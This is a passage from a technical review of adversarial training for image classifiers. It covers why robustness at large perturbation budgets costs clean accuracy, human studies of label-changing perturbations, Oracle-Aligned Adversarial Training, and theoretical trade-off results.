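The trade-off in TRADES also looks milder in these newer models. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 for a smaller vision transformer on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy barely changed, peaking at 71.31% with β = 3 and ending at 70.69%, so the higher weight reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

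Training methods are still improving. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) start from the leading recipe, which trains on synthetic images from a diffusion model (an image generator that learns by removing noise). They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the same image. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

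All these results are for budgets of 8/255 or less. In 2026 tests by Teymourian and colleagues, models trained with N-FGSM or SORA at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 had only 61% to 68% clean accuracy. Those models were trained without the synthetic images used for the best 8/255 results, so larger networks and more data might recover some of the loss.

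## Do large perturbations change the true class of an input?

Some large perturbations do change the true class, and this is the simplest explanation for the lost accuracy. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 frog starts to look like a deer at 16/255, but its training label is still "frog", which teaches the model something false about deer. Changes of true class on CIFAR-10 seem to be uncommon at 8/255, to affect some images at 16/255 and to be frequent at 32/255. They probably account for only part of the accuracy lost at 16/255.

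### Two opposite errors

The true class of an altered image is the label a person would give it. A perturbation is label-preserving if that label stays the same and label-changing if people would see a different class. A model can err by changing its prediction when the label stays the same, which is the error adversarial training targets, or by keeping its prediction when the label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that no single budget can prevent both errors.

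The norm of a perturbation is a poor measure of how much it changes what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. If a model classifies the original photograph correctly and is robust to every change of that size, it will still label the pineapple a goldfinch.

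Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of image x. Some changes larger than ε*(x) leave the class the same, and a model trained with a budget below ε*(x) may still fail on them. With a larger budget, the model is trained to give the old label to images that now show something else. A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any other image, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything.

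### People and models on altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at large budgets. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of another class to find a close match. It then moved the test digit's pixels towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

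Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one. With ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, the label changed for 21% of the digits altered by an algorithm and 26% of those altered by hand. With ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits got a new label.

The researchers then ran several models on the algorithm's successful examples. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from a few dozen digits at most, and the ordinary network did badly too. But in a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger budgets also agreed with people less often.

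One of the models was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 digits at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the accuracy it guarantees is measured against the original label, even when people no longer see that digit.

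However, this experiment doesn't show any loss of clean accuracy. All the models in the main comparison, robust or not, agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity of MNIST. Its digits are centred and straightened, so images like the altered ones may never occur in the dataset, and a model can mislabel them without getting any test digit wrong.

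A robust model also needs features that still predict the label after the attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe "overly-robust" features, which predict the label within a dataset but don't define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST even after changes of 0.4, although a person would not define an 8 that way.

They give a simple mathematical example. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature equal to +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, almost always matches the class in the dataset but rarely helps outside it. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore scores almost perfectly on the dataset, with or without an attack, even though the attack can change the true class.

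So label-changing perturbations can explain lost clean accuracy only if the altered frogs have enough in common with real deer that learning to call them frogs makes the model misclassify deer.

### How far apart are differently labelled images?

The most direct conflict would arise if one altered image lay within the training budget, ε, of both a frog photograph and a deer photograph, because the classifier would be trained to give that image both labels and can give only one. This can only happen if the two photographs are at most 2ε apart.

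Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest pair of differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54/255.

| Training budget (ε) | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes | Can the training balls overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16/255 (0.063) | 54/255 (0.212) | No |
| 16/255 | 32/255 (0.125) | 54/255 (0.212) | No |
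| 32/255 | 64/255 (0.251) | 54/255 (0.212) | Yes, for the closest pairs |

Overlap starts at a budget of about 27/255, so it can't explain any of the loss at 8/255 or 16/255. It could contribute at 32/255, but only through pairs of images less than 64/255 apart. Even at 32/255, no clean test image falls inside the training ball of an image from another class, because every test image is at least 0.220, or about 56/255, from the training images of other classes.

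Yang and colleagues also prove that if all the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy at a budget of r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A frog image altered within this budget is at most r from the frog class and at least 2r − r = r from every other class, so no other class is nearer. They conclude that the trade-off on these datasets comes from the training methods and is not inherent.

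Their results at 8/255 support this. A network trained with PGD had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. It had little trouble fitting the required labels within the training balls, but its robustness generalized poorly to new images.

The theorem requires separation between all the images that could occur, but Yang and colleagues could only measure it between images in the dataset, a limitation they acknowledge. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 photographs, so even if its frogs and deer are far apart, a deer image outside the dataset could lie within 16/255 of a frog.

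A perturbation of 0.3 can change the true class of an MNIST digit. People gave new labels to 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm altered by 0.3. This happened even though the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap.

Images are also easily far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because two CIFAR-10 images are at least 54/255 apart if just one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by that much. This is nearly always true of photographs of different animals, but also of two photographs of the same frog taken from slightly different angles. A large ℓ∞ distance between two images is therefore weak evidence that a person would need a large change to see one class instead of the other.

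### What people see in altered photographs

Researchers have often judged by eye how large a perturbation must be to change an image's true class. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that perturbations in CIFAR-10 images are "barely detectable" at 16/255 and that people can no longer recognise the class above 30/255. Addepalli and colleagues reached a similar view, as described earlier.

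Experiments suggest that "imperceptible" is too strong a word for perturbations of 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognized more than 80% of the images perturbed at that budget as altered. But people can notice an alteration without seeing a different class, and fewer studies have asked people to label the images.

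*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study for CIFAR-10. Its model, which led the RobustBench ranking discussed earlier, failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the altered versions.

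An image counted as valid if two of these four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, or just under 3% of the test set, most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the model, which suggests that the true class had changed. Most of the other invalid images were too ambiguous to label.

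This is a small study by people who knew the project, and some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognise even before an attack. But people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attacks clearly made the images harder to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming they would get right every image that the model did. Removing the invalid images would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

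*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also describes an anecdote from a lecture. The audience chose from a short list of classes for two images altered within 8/255. Most people labeled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the attacked model did. The two images were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

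Label changes are much more common at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reliably fooled people with ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018).

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a larger experiment with 119 people and nine categories of animal. They altered ImageNet photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 30, or roughly 20/255 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. When the attack used an adversarially trained network, people's answers no longer matched the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

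Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network barely affected people. Adversarial training attacks the model being trained. As that model becomes more robust, fooling it increasingly requires changes that people also recognise, so training may produce more images whose true class has changed, which then confuse the model. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks used in training can also create invalid images.

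The budget needed to change an image's true class also varies between images. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast photographs could change class at fairly small budgets, while high-contrast ones kept their class even at 24/255. A budget of 16/255 may therefore be too large for a pale bird against a pale sky and unnecessarily small for a black horse on snow. This is one reason to give each example its own budget.

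There seems to be no comparable study of how people label CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 16/255, the budget that matters most here. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) points out that researchers also had not measured how people perceive large perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged.

### Training that allows for label changes

If wrong labels cause the damage, correcting them should help. People can label a small set of images, as ten participants did with 500 altered MNIST digits for use in training in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). But ordinary adversarial training creates new altered images at every step, too many for people to label.

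Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, or OA-AT, tries to get a similar benefit without human labels. Addepalli and colleagues built it on TRADES and AWP. The "oracle" is the person whose label defines the true class. With a maximum budget of 16/255, training runs as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, the budget stays at 4/255. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
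2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, three-quarters of the way through, the method assumes that attacks preserve the label. The model learns to classify clean images correctly and to give the same output for each attacked image as for its clean version.
3. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of step. One uses an ordinary attack, which may change the label, and relaxes the target for the attacked image.
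4. The other uses an attack designed to preserve the label and keeps the strict target.

The relaxed target is a mixture of two of the model's own outputs. The method first attacks the image with a budget at least as large as the maximum, such as 24/255, then shrinks the change to fit the current budget. If x is the clean image, f is the model's list of class probabilities and δ̂ is the larger change, the target for the smaller change is

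α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ̂).

Suppose the model gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the heavily altered image 20% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target becomes 76% frog and 18% deer. This target still favours "frog", but it no longer trains the model to ignore the deer-like features completely. Setting α = 1 would restore the strict target.

For the label-preserving attack, the method searches for a change that maximises

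cross-entropy − λ·LPIPS(x, x + δ).

LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares a neural network's internal representations of two images. Subtracting it penalises changes to the image's apparent content, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The standard version of LPIPS, which uses an ordinarily trained AlexNet, could not separate label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones. Addepalli and colleagues therefore replaced AlexNet with a running average of the model they were training, which could separate them. Both α and λ increase during training.

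Both kinds of step thus rely on the model itself in place of human judgement. This is a reasonable approximation if a robust model responds to images roughly as people do, but Addepalli and colleagues collected no human labels to check it. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that neither pixel norms nor distances based on deep networks matched human perception, which gives some reason to doubt the approximation.

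The results on CIFAR-10 are good. The table compares OA-AT with AWP, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, at the best of several training budgets. The last column uses two gradient-free attacks, Square and RayS. Addepalli and colleagues prefer them at 16/255 because they tend not to change the image's true class, whereas a gradient attack may turn the frog into a deer, so that the model's answer of "deer" is wrongly counted as a mistake.

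| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.23% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.05% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 23.11% | 30.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 26.57% | 35.31% |

OA-AT gained robustness at both budgets with almost no change in clean accuracy, and it took no longer to train than AWP. It also avoided most of the performance loss that ordinary PGD training shows at 16/255. To see how much of this came from its treatment of label changes, Addepalli and colleagues trained versions without the perceptual distance, the mixed targets or both. The next table gives their results for ResNet-18, along with those for the earlier PGD model. Robust accuracy is measured under a strong gradient attack.

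| Training at up to 16/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| Without the perceptual distance | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| Without mixed targets | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Ordinary PGD training | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |

Full OA-AT had 15.3 points more clean accuracy than PGD training. Without the two components designed for label changes, it was still 12.2 points ahead, so those components added only 3.1 points. They also lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points.

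Most of the improvement must come from the other differences, which include the TRADES-style loss, AWP's weight perturbation, weight averaging and the rising budget. The rising budget may matter a lot. It averages only 8.5/255 over training, so the model trains little on attacks near 16/255.

That makes it hard to say how much harm label changes do. Starting with small budgets also reduces the number of label-changing images in training, which may account for some of the 12.2 points, and the mixed targets only partly correct the labels. Still, a model trained to give the original label throughout the ball kept 77% clean accuracy, which is strong evidence that wrong labels aren't the main reason PGD training fell to 65%.

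## Would a perfectly trained robust model still lose clean accuracy?

Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a robust model would still lose clean accuracy in some cases. Researchers have proved this for several simple kinds of data, but for other kinds a single classifier can have both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Researchers do not yet know which kinds photographs resemble more.

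A trade-off can also come from having too few training examples, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows. The results here mostly exclude this cause by assuming the full data distribution is known.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable is a small mathematical model by Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

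- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d has mean ηy and a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.95, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features to get high clean accuracy.

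Suppose d = 10,000, so η = 0.03. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − α, its robust accuracy at any budget of 2η or more is at most

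αp/(1 − p).

In the proof, an example is "agreeing" if its strong feature matches its label and "conflicting" if it does not. Let a and c be the classifier's error rates on clean agreeing and clean conflicting examples, averaged over the two labels.

1. A share p of examples are agreeing, so the clean error is pa + (1 − p)c, which is at most α.
2. The attacker reverses the weak features and leaves the strong one alone. An agreeing example with label +1 then looks exactly like a clean conflicting example with label −1. The classifier has to treat them the same way, so it is right about the attacked example only when it would be wrong about the clean one. This happens at rate c.
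3. An attacked conflicting example likewise looks like a clean agreeing example of the other class, so the classifier is right about it at rate a. Its accuracy under this attack is pc + (1 − p)a.
4. Multiplying the inequality in step 1 by p/(1 − p) gives pc + p²a/(1 − p) ≤ αp/(1 − p). Since p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The accuracy in step 3 therefore cannot exceed αp/(1 − p).

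With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19α, where α is the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. In this model, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points regardless of the amount of training data.

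Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds this solution for one type of linear classifier, the support vector machine. The resulting classifier puts no weight on the weak features and has an accuracy of p both with and without an attack. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

In this model, all the loss in clean accuracy occurs at small budgets, and raising the budget from 0.06 to 1 causes no further loss. Real networks lose accuracy more gradually. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, its clean accuracy was 92.20%, 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. One would expect this gradual decline if real features vary in strength.

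They also looked for the mechanism in a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s in MNIST. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence for the mechanism in linear models, but a deep network can combine weak pixels into stronger features.

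The theorem depends on p being less than 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no clean accuracy.

### When the best robust and best clean classifiers coincide

For normally distributed data it is possible to write down the best robust classifier exactly. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, do this for two classes centred at +μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction and an ℓ2 attacker. If the first class makes up a share π of the data, the classifier with the best clean accuracy predicts the sign of

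x·μ − q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

The best robust classifier predicts the sign of

(1 − ε/‖μ‖)(x·μ) − q/2,

provided that ε is less than ‖μ‖. The attacker can in effect move each class a distance ε towards the other, so the best defence is the classifier that would be best for two closer classes.

If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two formulas give the same predictions. Robustness then doesn't reduce clean accuracy at any budget below ‖μ‖. Robust accuracy still falls as ε grows, but no other classifier would do better.

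If one class is rarer, the threshold moves. Dobriban and colleagues use the example of ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, where the threshold on x·μ doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. Their formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Best robust | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

The overall loss is only 2.5 points, but it is entirely in the rarer class. As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity, so the best robust classifier ends up always predicting the common class. These limits apply to deep networks too, because Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is a linear one with clean and robust accuracy at least as high.

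A third class can create a trade-off even when all classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10. Suppose three classes are centred at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the classifier predicts the middle class on some interval. If that interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push any point out of it, so removing the interval is better for robustness.

In this example, the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues imply that the best clean classifier is also the best robust one up to a budget of about 0.09, so clean accuracy stays at 58.9%. Above that budget, the best robust classifier (among those that cut the line at no more than two points) never predicts the middle class, and clean accuracy drops abruptly to 56.1%.

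### How the best robust classifier turns away from the best clean one

The features in those examples all have the same variance. When variances differ, the best robust classifier also relies on different features. For two equally common classes and an ℓ2 attacker, the best clean classifier gives an independent feature with mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The best robust classifier gives it a weight of

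μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero when ε = 0 and grows with the budget. At small budgets the classifier favours features with little variance, even if the difference between the classes is small. At large budgets τ swamps the variances, and the weights depend mainly on how far apart the class means are.

For example, a large but noisy feature with mean ±2 and variance 4 gives 84% clean accuracy on its own, and a small but consistent one with mean ±0.5 and variance 0.1 gives 94%. The table shows the formula's results for a classifier that can use both.

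| Budget (ℓ2) | Weight on the small feature divided by weight on the large one | Clean accuracy of the best robust classifier | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the best clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 96.2% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 91.4% | 81.6% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 87.2% | 71.4% | 20.8% |

Raising the budget from 0 to 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 point, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by almost 5 more. By the time the budget reaches 1, the classifier relies mostly on the noisy feature because the attacker can easily reverse the consistent one.

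An ℓ∞ attacker has a similar effect. If all variances are 1, the best robust weights come from moving each μᵢ towards zero by ε and dropping any feature whose mean is within ε of zero. With means of 2 and 1, a budget of 0.5 changes the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 3:1, and a budget of 1 removes the weaker feature. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that no non-linear classifier can improve on the linear solution for such data.

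In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano extended the ℓ2 result to linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. A linear transformer reads labelled examples of a new task and then classifies a new input without further training. Kumano trained these models adversarially on many tasks with this kind of normally distributed data, keeping the examples clean and attacking only the final input.

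Kumano proves that, if the model has enough layers, its robust error on new tasks approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach. Its clean error is a different matter. Let r be the number of different variances among the directions that help to separate the classes. With unlimited tasks and examples, the model's clean error exceeds the lowest possible by

- zero, if ε = 0 or r = 1
- a fixed positive amount, if ε > 0 and r is at least 2.

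The example in the table has r = 2, so it meets the second condition. Real data would almost always meet it too, since exactly equal variances are rare. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the loss, and the table shows that it can be tiny at small budgets.

Kumano also tested standard six-layer transformers on two-class tasks built from photographs. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. Robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256. These models had limited data, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the loss in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

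### Predicting a number instead of a class

Linear regression gives another exact answer. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that y = x·θ₀ plus noise with variance σ², and that the features in x are independent with variance 1. A model with weights θ predicts x·θ. Leaving out a scaling factor, its average squared error on clean data is

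S = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

An ℓ2 attacker can always increase the size of the prediction error by ε‖θ‖. Squaring the larger error and averaging gives

S + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖·√S.

Both new terms grow with ‖θ‖, so smaller weights reduce the harm from an attack. The best robust solution is the true weights scaled down to θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ depends on ε and the noise. It points in the same direction as θ₀, but its predictions are systematically too close to zero.

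When the noise and the true weights are equally large (σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1) and ε = 0.5, the best robust weights are the true weights scaled down to about 52%. Compared with using the true weights, this raises clean error from 1 to 1.23 and lowers error under attack from 2.05 to 1.76.

With any noise, even a small budget makes some shrinkage worthwhile. Without noise, the formula gives no shrinkage until ε exceeds √(2/π), or about 0.8, so up to that point the true weights are best for both clean and robust performance.

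More data doesn't remove this trade-off. Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off curve as the number of examples per parameter grows. When there are fewer examples than parameters, adversarial training can lower clean error, because shrinking the weights also reduces overfitting. Once data is plentiful, adversarial training raises clean error. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends the trade-off curve to attacks measured in other norms.

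### Is the model too simple?

The models that researchers train show a trade-off, but a model without one may still exist. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example that is similar to the weak features above but has the opposite result. Each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.5.

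A linear classifier can add up the features. With 22,500 of them, the sum averages 450 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 150, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. But the attacker can move the sum by 11,250. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has substantial robust error on this data. For those that simply add up some of the features,

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

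for some positive constant γ. As clean error goes to zero, robust error must go to 100%.

The classifier can easily avoid this problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before adding them up. Every original feature has one of these two values, so rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and the classifier is then 99.9% accurate with or without an attack.

Rounding would not work in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Their weak features vary continuously, and the attack gives them exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. This destroys the information in those features, whereas in Nakkiran's example the information remains but a linear classifier cannot recover it.

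In Nakkiran's other example, one feature reveals the label, but a small perturbation can erase it. The remaining features also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. A perfectly robust and accurate classifier therefore exists, but no practical one could match it. So a perfectly trained network could still lose accuracy because it is too small, even if the data doesn't force a trade-off.

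### Should the original label still count?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from how researchers define robustness. Suppose that images like x are frogs 90% of the time, and images like a nearby x′ are frogs 60% of the time. The usual definition compares the model's output at x′ with the probabilities at x, so it penalises a model that correctly gives 60% at x′. As a result, a model that gave the true probabilities for every image would not be optimal under this definition.

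Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the model's output at each point with the true probabilities at the same point:

- usual robust error: the average over x of the largest gap between p(y|x) and the model's output at x′
- SCORE: the average over x of the largest gap between p(y|x′) and the model's output at x′.

Here x′ can be any point within the budget. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero and the lowest possible clean error, so robustness and clean accuracy no longer conflict.

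SCORE is hard to minimise directly because nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. Pang and colleagues prove that, if the gap is a proper distance, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant C, which measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore helps at first. Once it falls below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE, because the model has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to roughly that value.

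This is a good explanation of how adversarial training can smooth a model too much. It led Pang and colleagues to replace the usual measure of the gap with squared error, and their method reached the top ranks of RobustBench at the time.

But I don't think a new definition solves the practical problem. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the true probabilities have a SCORE of zero, yet a classifier that follows them is wrong on over 99% of attacked examples. If an attacker alters a photo of a frog, the user still wants the answer "frog". SCORE is more appropriate when the perturbation changes what the image shows, as some do at 16/255.

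### How far does the decision boundary move?

Even if some loss is unavoidable, it may be small. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far robust training can move the boundary between two classes. They allow any classifier and compare the region where the best clean classifier predicts one class with the corresponding region for the best robust classifier. Within any bounded part of the input space, no point of either region is farther from the other region than

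- a constant times √ε, if the clean boundary may have corners
- a constant times ε, if the clean boundary is smooth.

These rates are the best possible in general. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers used ε^(1/(d + 2)). For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so this term is 0.999 when ε = 0.03, which made the earlier bound useless for images.

The new theorem applies only when both classes have continuous densities whose difference grows steadily with distance from the boundary. Then a small movement of the boundary lowers clean accuracy very little, because inputs near it are almost equally likely to belong to either class. If the boundary is smooth, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink roughly with the square of ε. In the example with a rarer class, halving ε from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the loss from 2.5 points to 0.4.

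Conclusions about large budgets are harder to draw, because the constant in the bound depends on the data and, for smooth boundaries, typically grows in proportion to d. At ε = 8/255, d times ε is about 96 for a CIFAR-10 image, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound would allow the boundary to move anywhere.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast it with their own. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the data and study what happens as ε becomes small, whereas Tsipras and colleagues need ε to be at least 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features.

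### Which assumptions fit photographs?

The answer depends mainly on whether the attack can make images of different classes impossible to tell apart. When each class follows a normal distribution, the classes overlap everywhere, so even the best clean classifier makes mistakes, and a larger budget increases the overlap. If the classes are far enough apart for the theorem of Yang and colleagues to apply, no trade-off is necessary, but measurements on a dataset can't show whether the classes are that far apart across all possible photographs.

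Nakkiran assumes that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust because people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a perfectly trained robust model could match people and still have lower clean accuracy than an ordinary model.

Progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 suggests that most of the original loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. Better training might also close the remaining gap of about 4 points to the best ordinary models, or that gap could be unavoidable. At 16/255, an unavoidable loss is more likely because the attacker can reverse more features and sometimes change the true class.

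Part of this may become directly testable. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives ways to compute the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on a given set of examples. A high minimum would show that the budget is too large for any network to reach low robust error on those examples. A low minimum would show only that the examples in the set are separable. Neither result would show how much clean accuracy the best robust classifier loses.

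## Why does training itself break down at large budgets?

Training at a large budget can fail even when a good robust classifier exists. Multi-step training may get stuck near its random starting weights. One-step training uses less compute, but the model may suddenly lose nearly all its robustness. Better starting weights or a better attack can often prevent these failures. But at some budgets no classifier can do well, so better optimisation won't help.

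### A model with one weight

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single input, x = 1, and a single weight, θ. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. As in the linear case described earlier, the worst attack adds a penalty, here ε|θ|, so the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

Gradient descent lowers θ wherever the slope of this loss is positive. Near θ = 0, where training starts, the slopes are:

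| Budget | Slope just below zero | Slope just above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With a budget of 0.6, θ still moves in the right direction, but the slope where θ is below zero is less than half its usual size, so progress is slow. With a budget of 1.2, the slope changes sign at θ = 0, so the best weight is zero and the model gives the same output for every input.

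Liu and colleagues prove that this happens to every linear classifier once the budget is large enough. For the logistic regression described earlier, with two equally common classes, the threshold is the most informative pixel's average distance from the midpoint between the classes. If that distance is 12 brightness levels, any budget of 12 or more makes all-zero weights optimal. Optimisation still works, because the loss has a single valley and gradient descent finds the bottom, but the classifier there is useless.

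### Erratic updates in deep networks

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose loss can have many valleys, but the sudden change in slope also affects them. For a smooth network with weights θ₁ or θ₂, Liu and colleagues prove that

change in gradient ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB.

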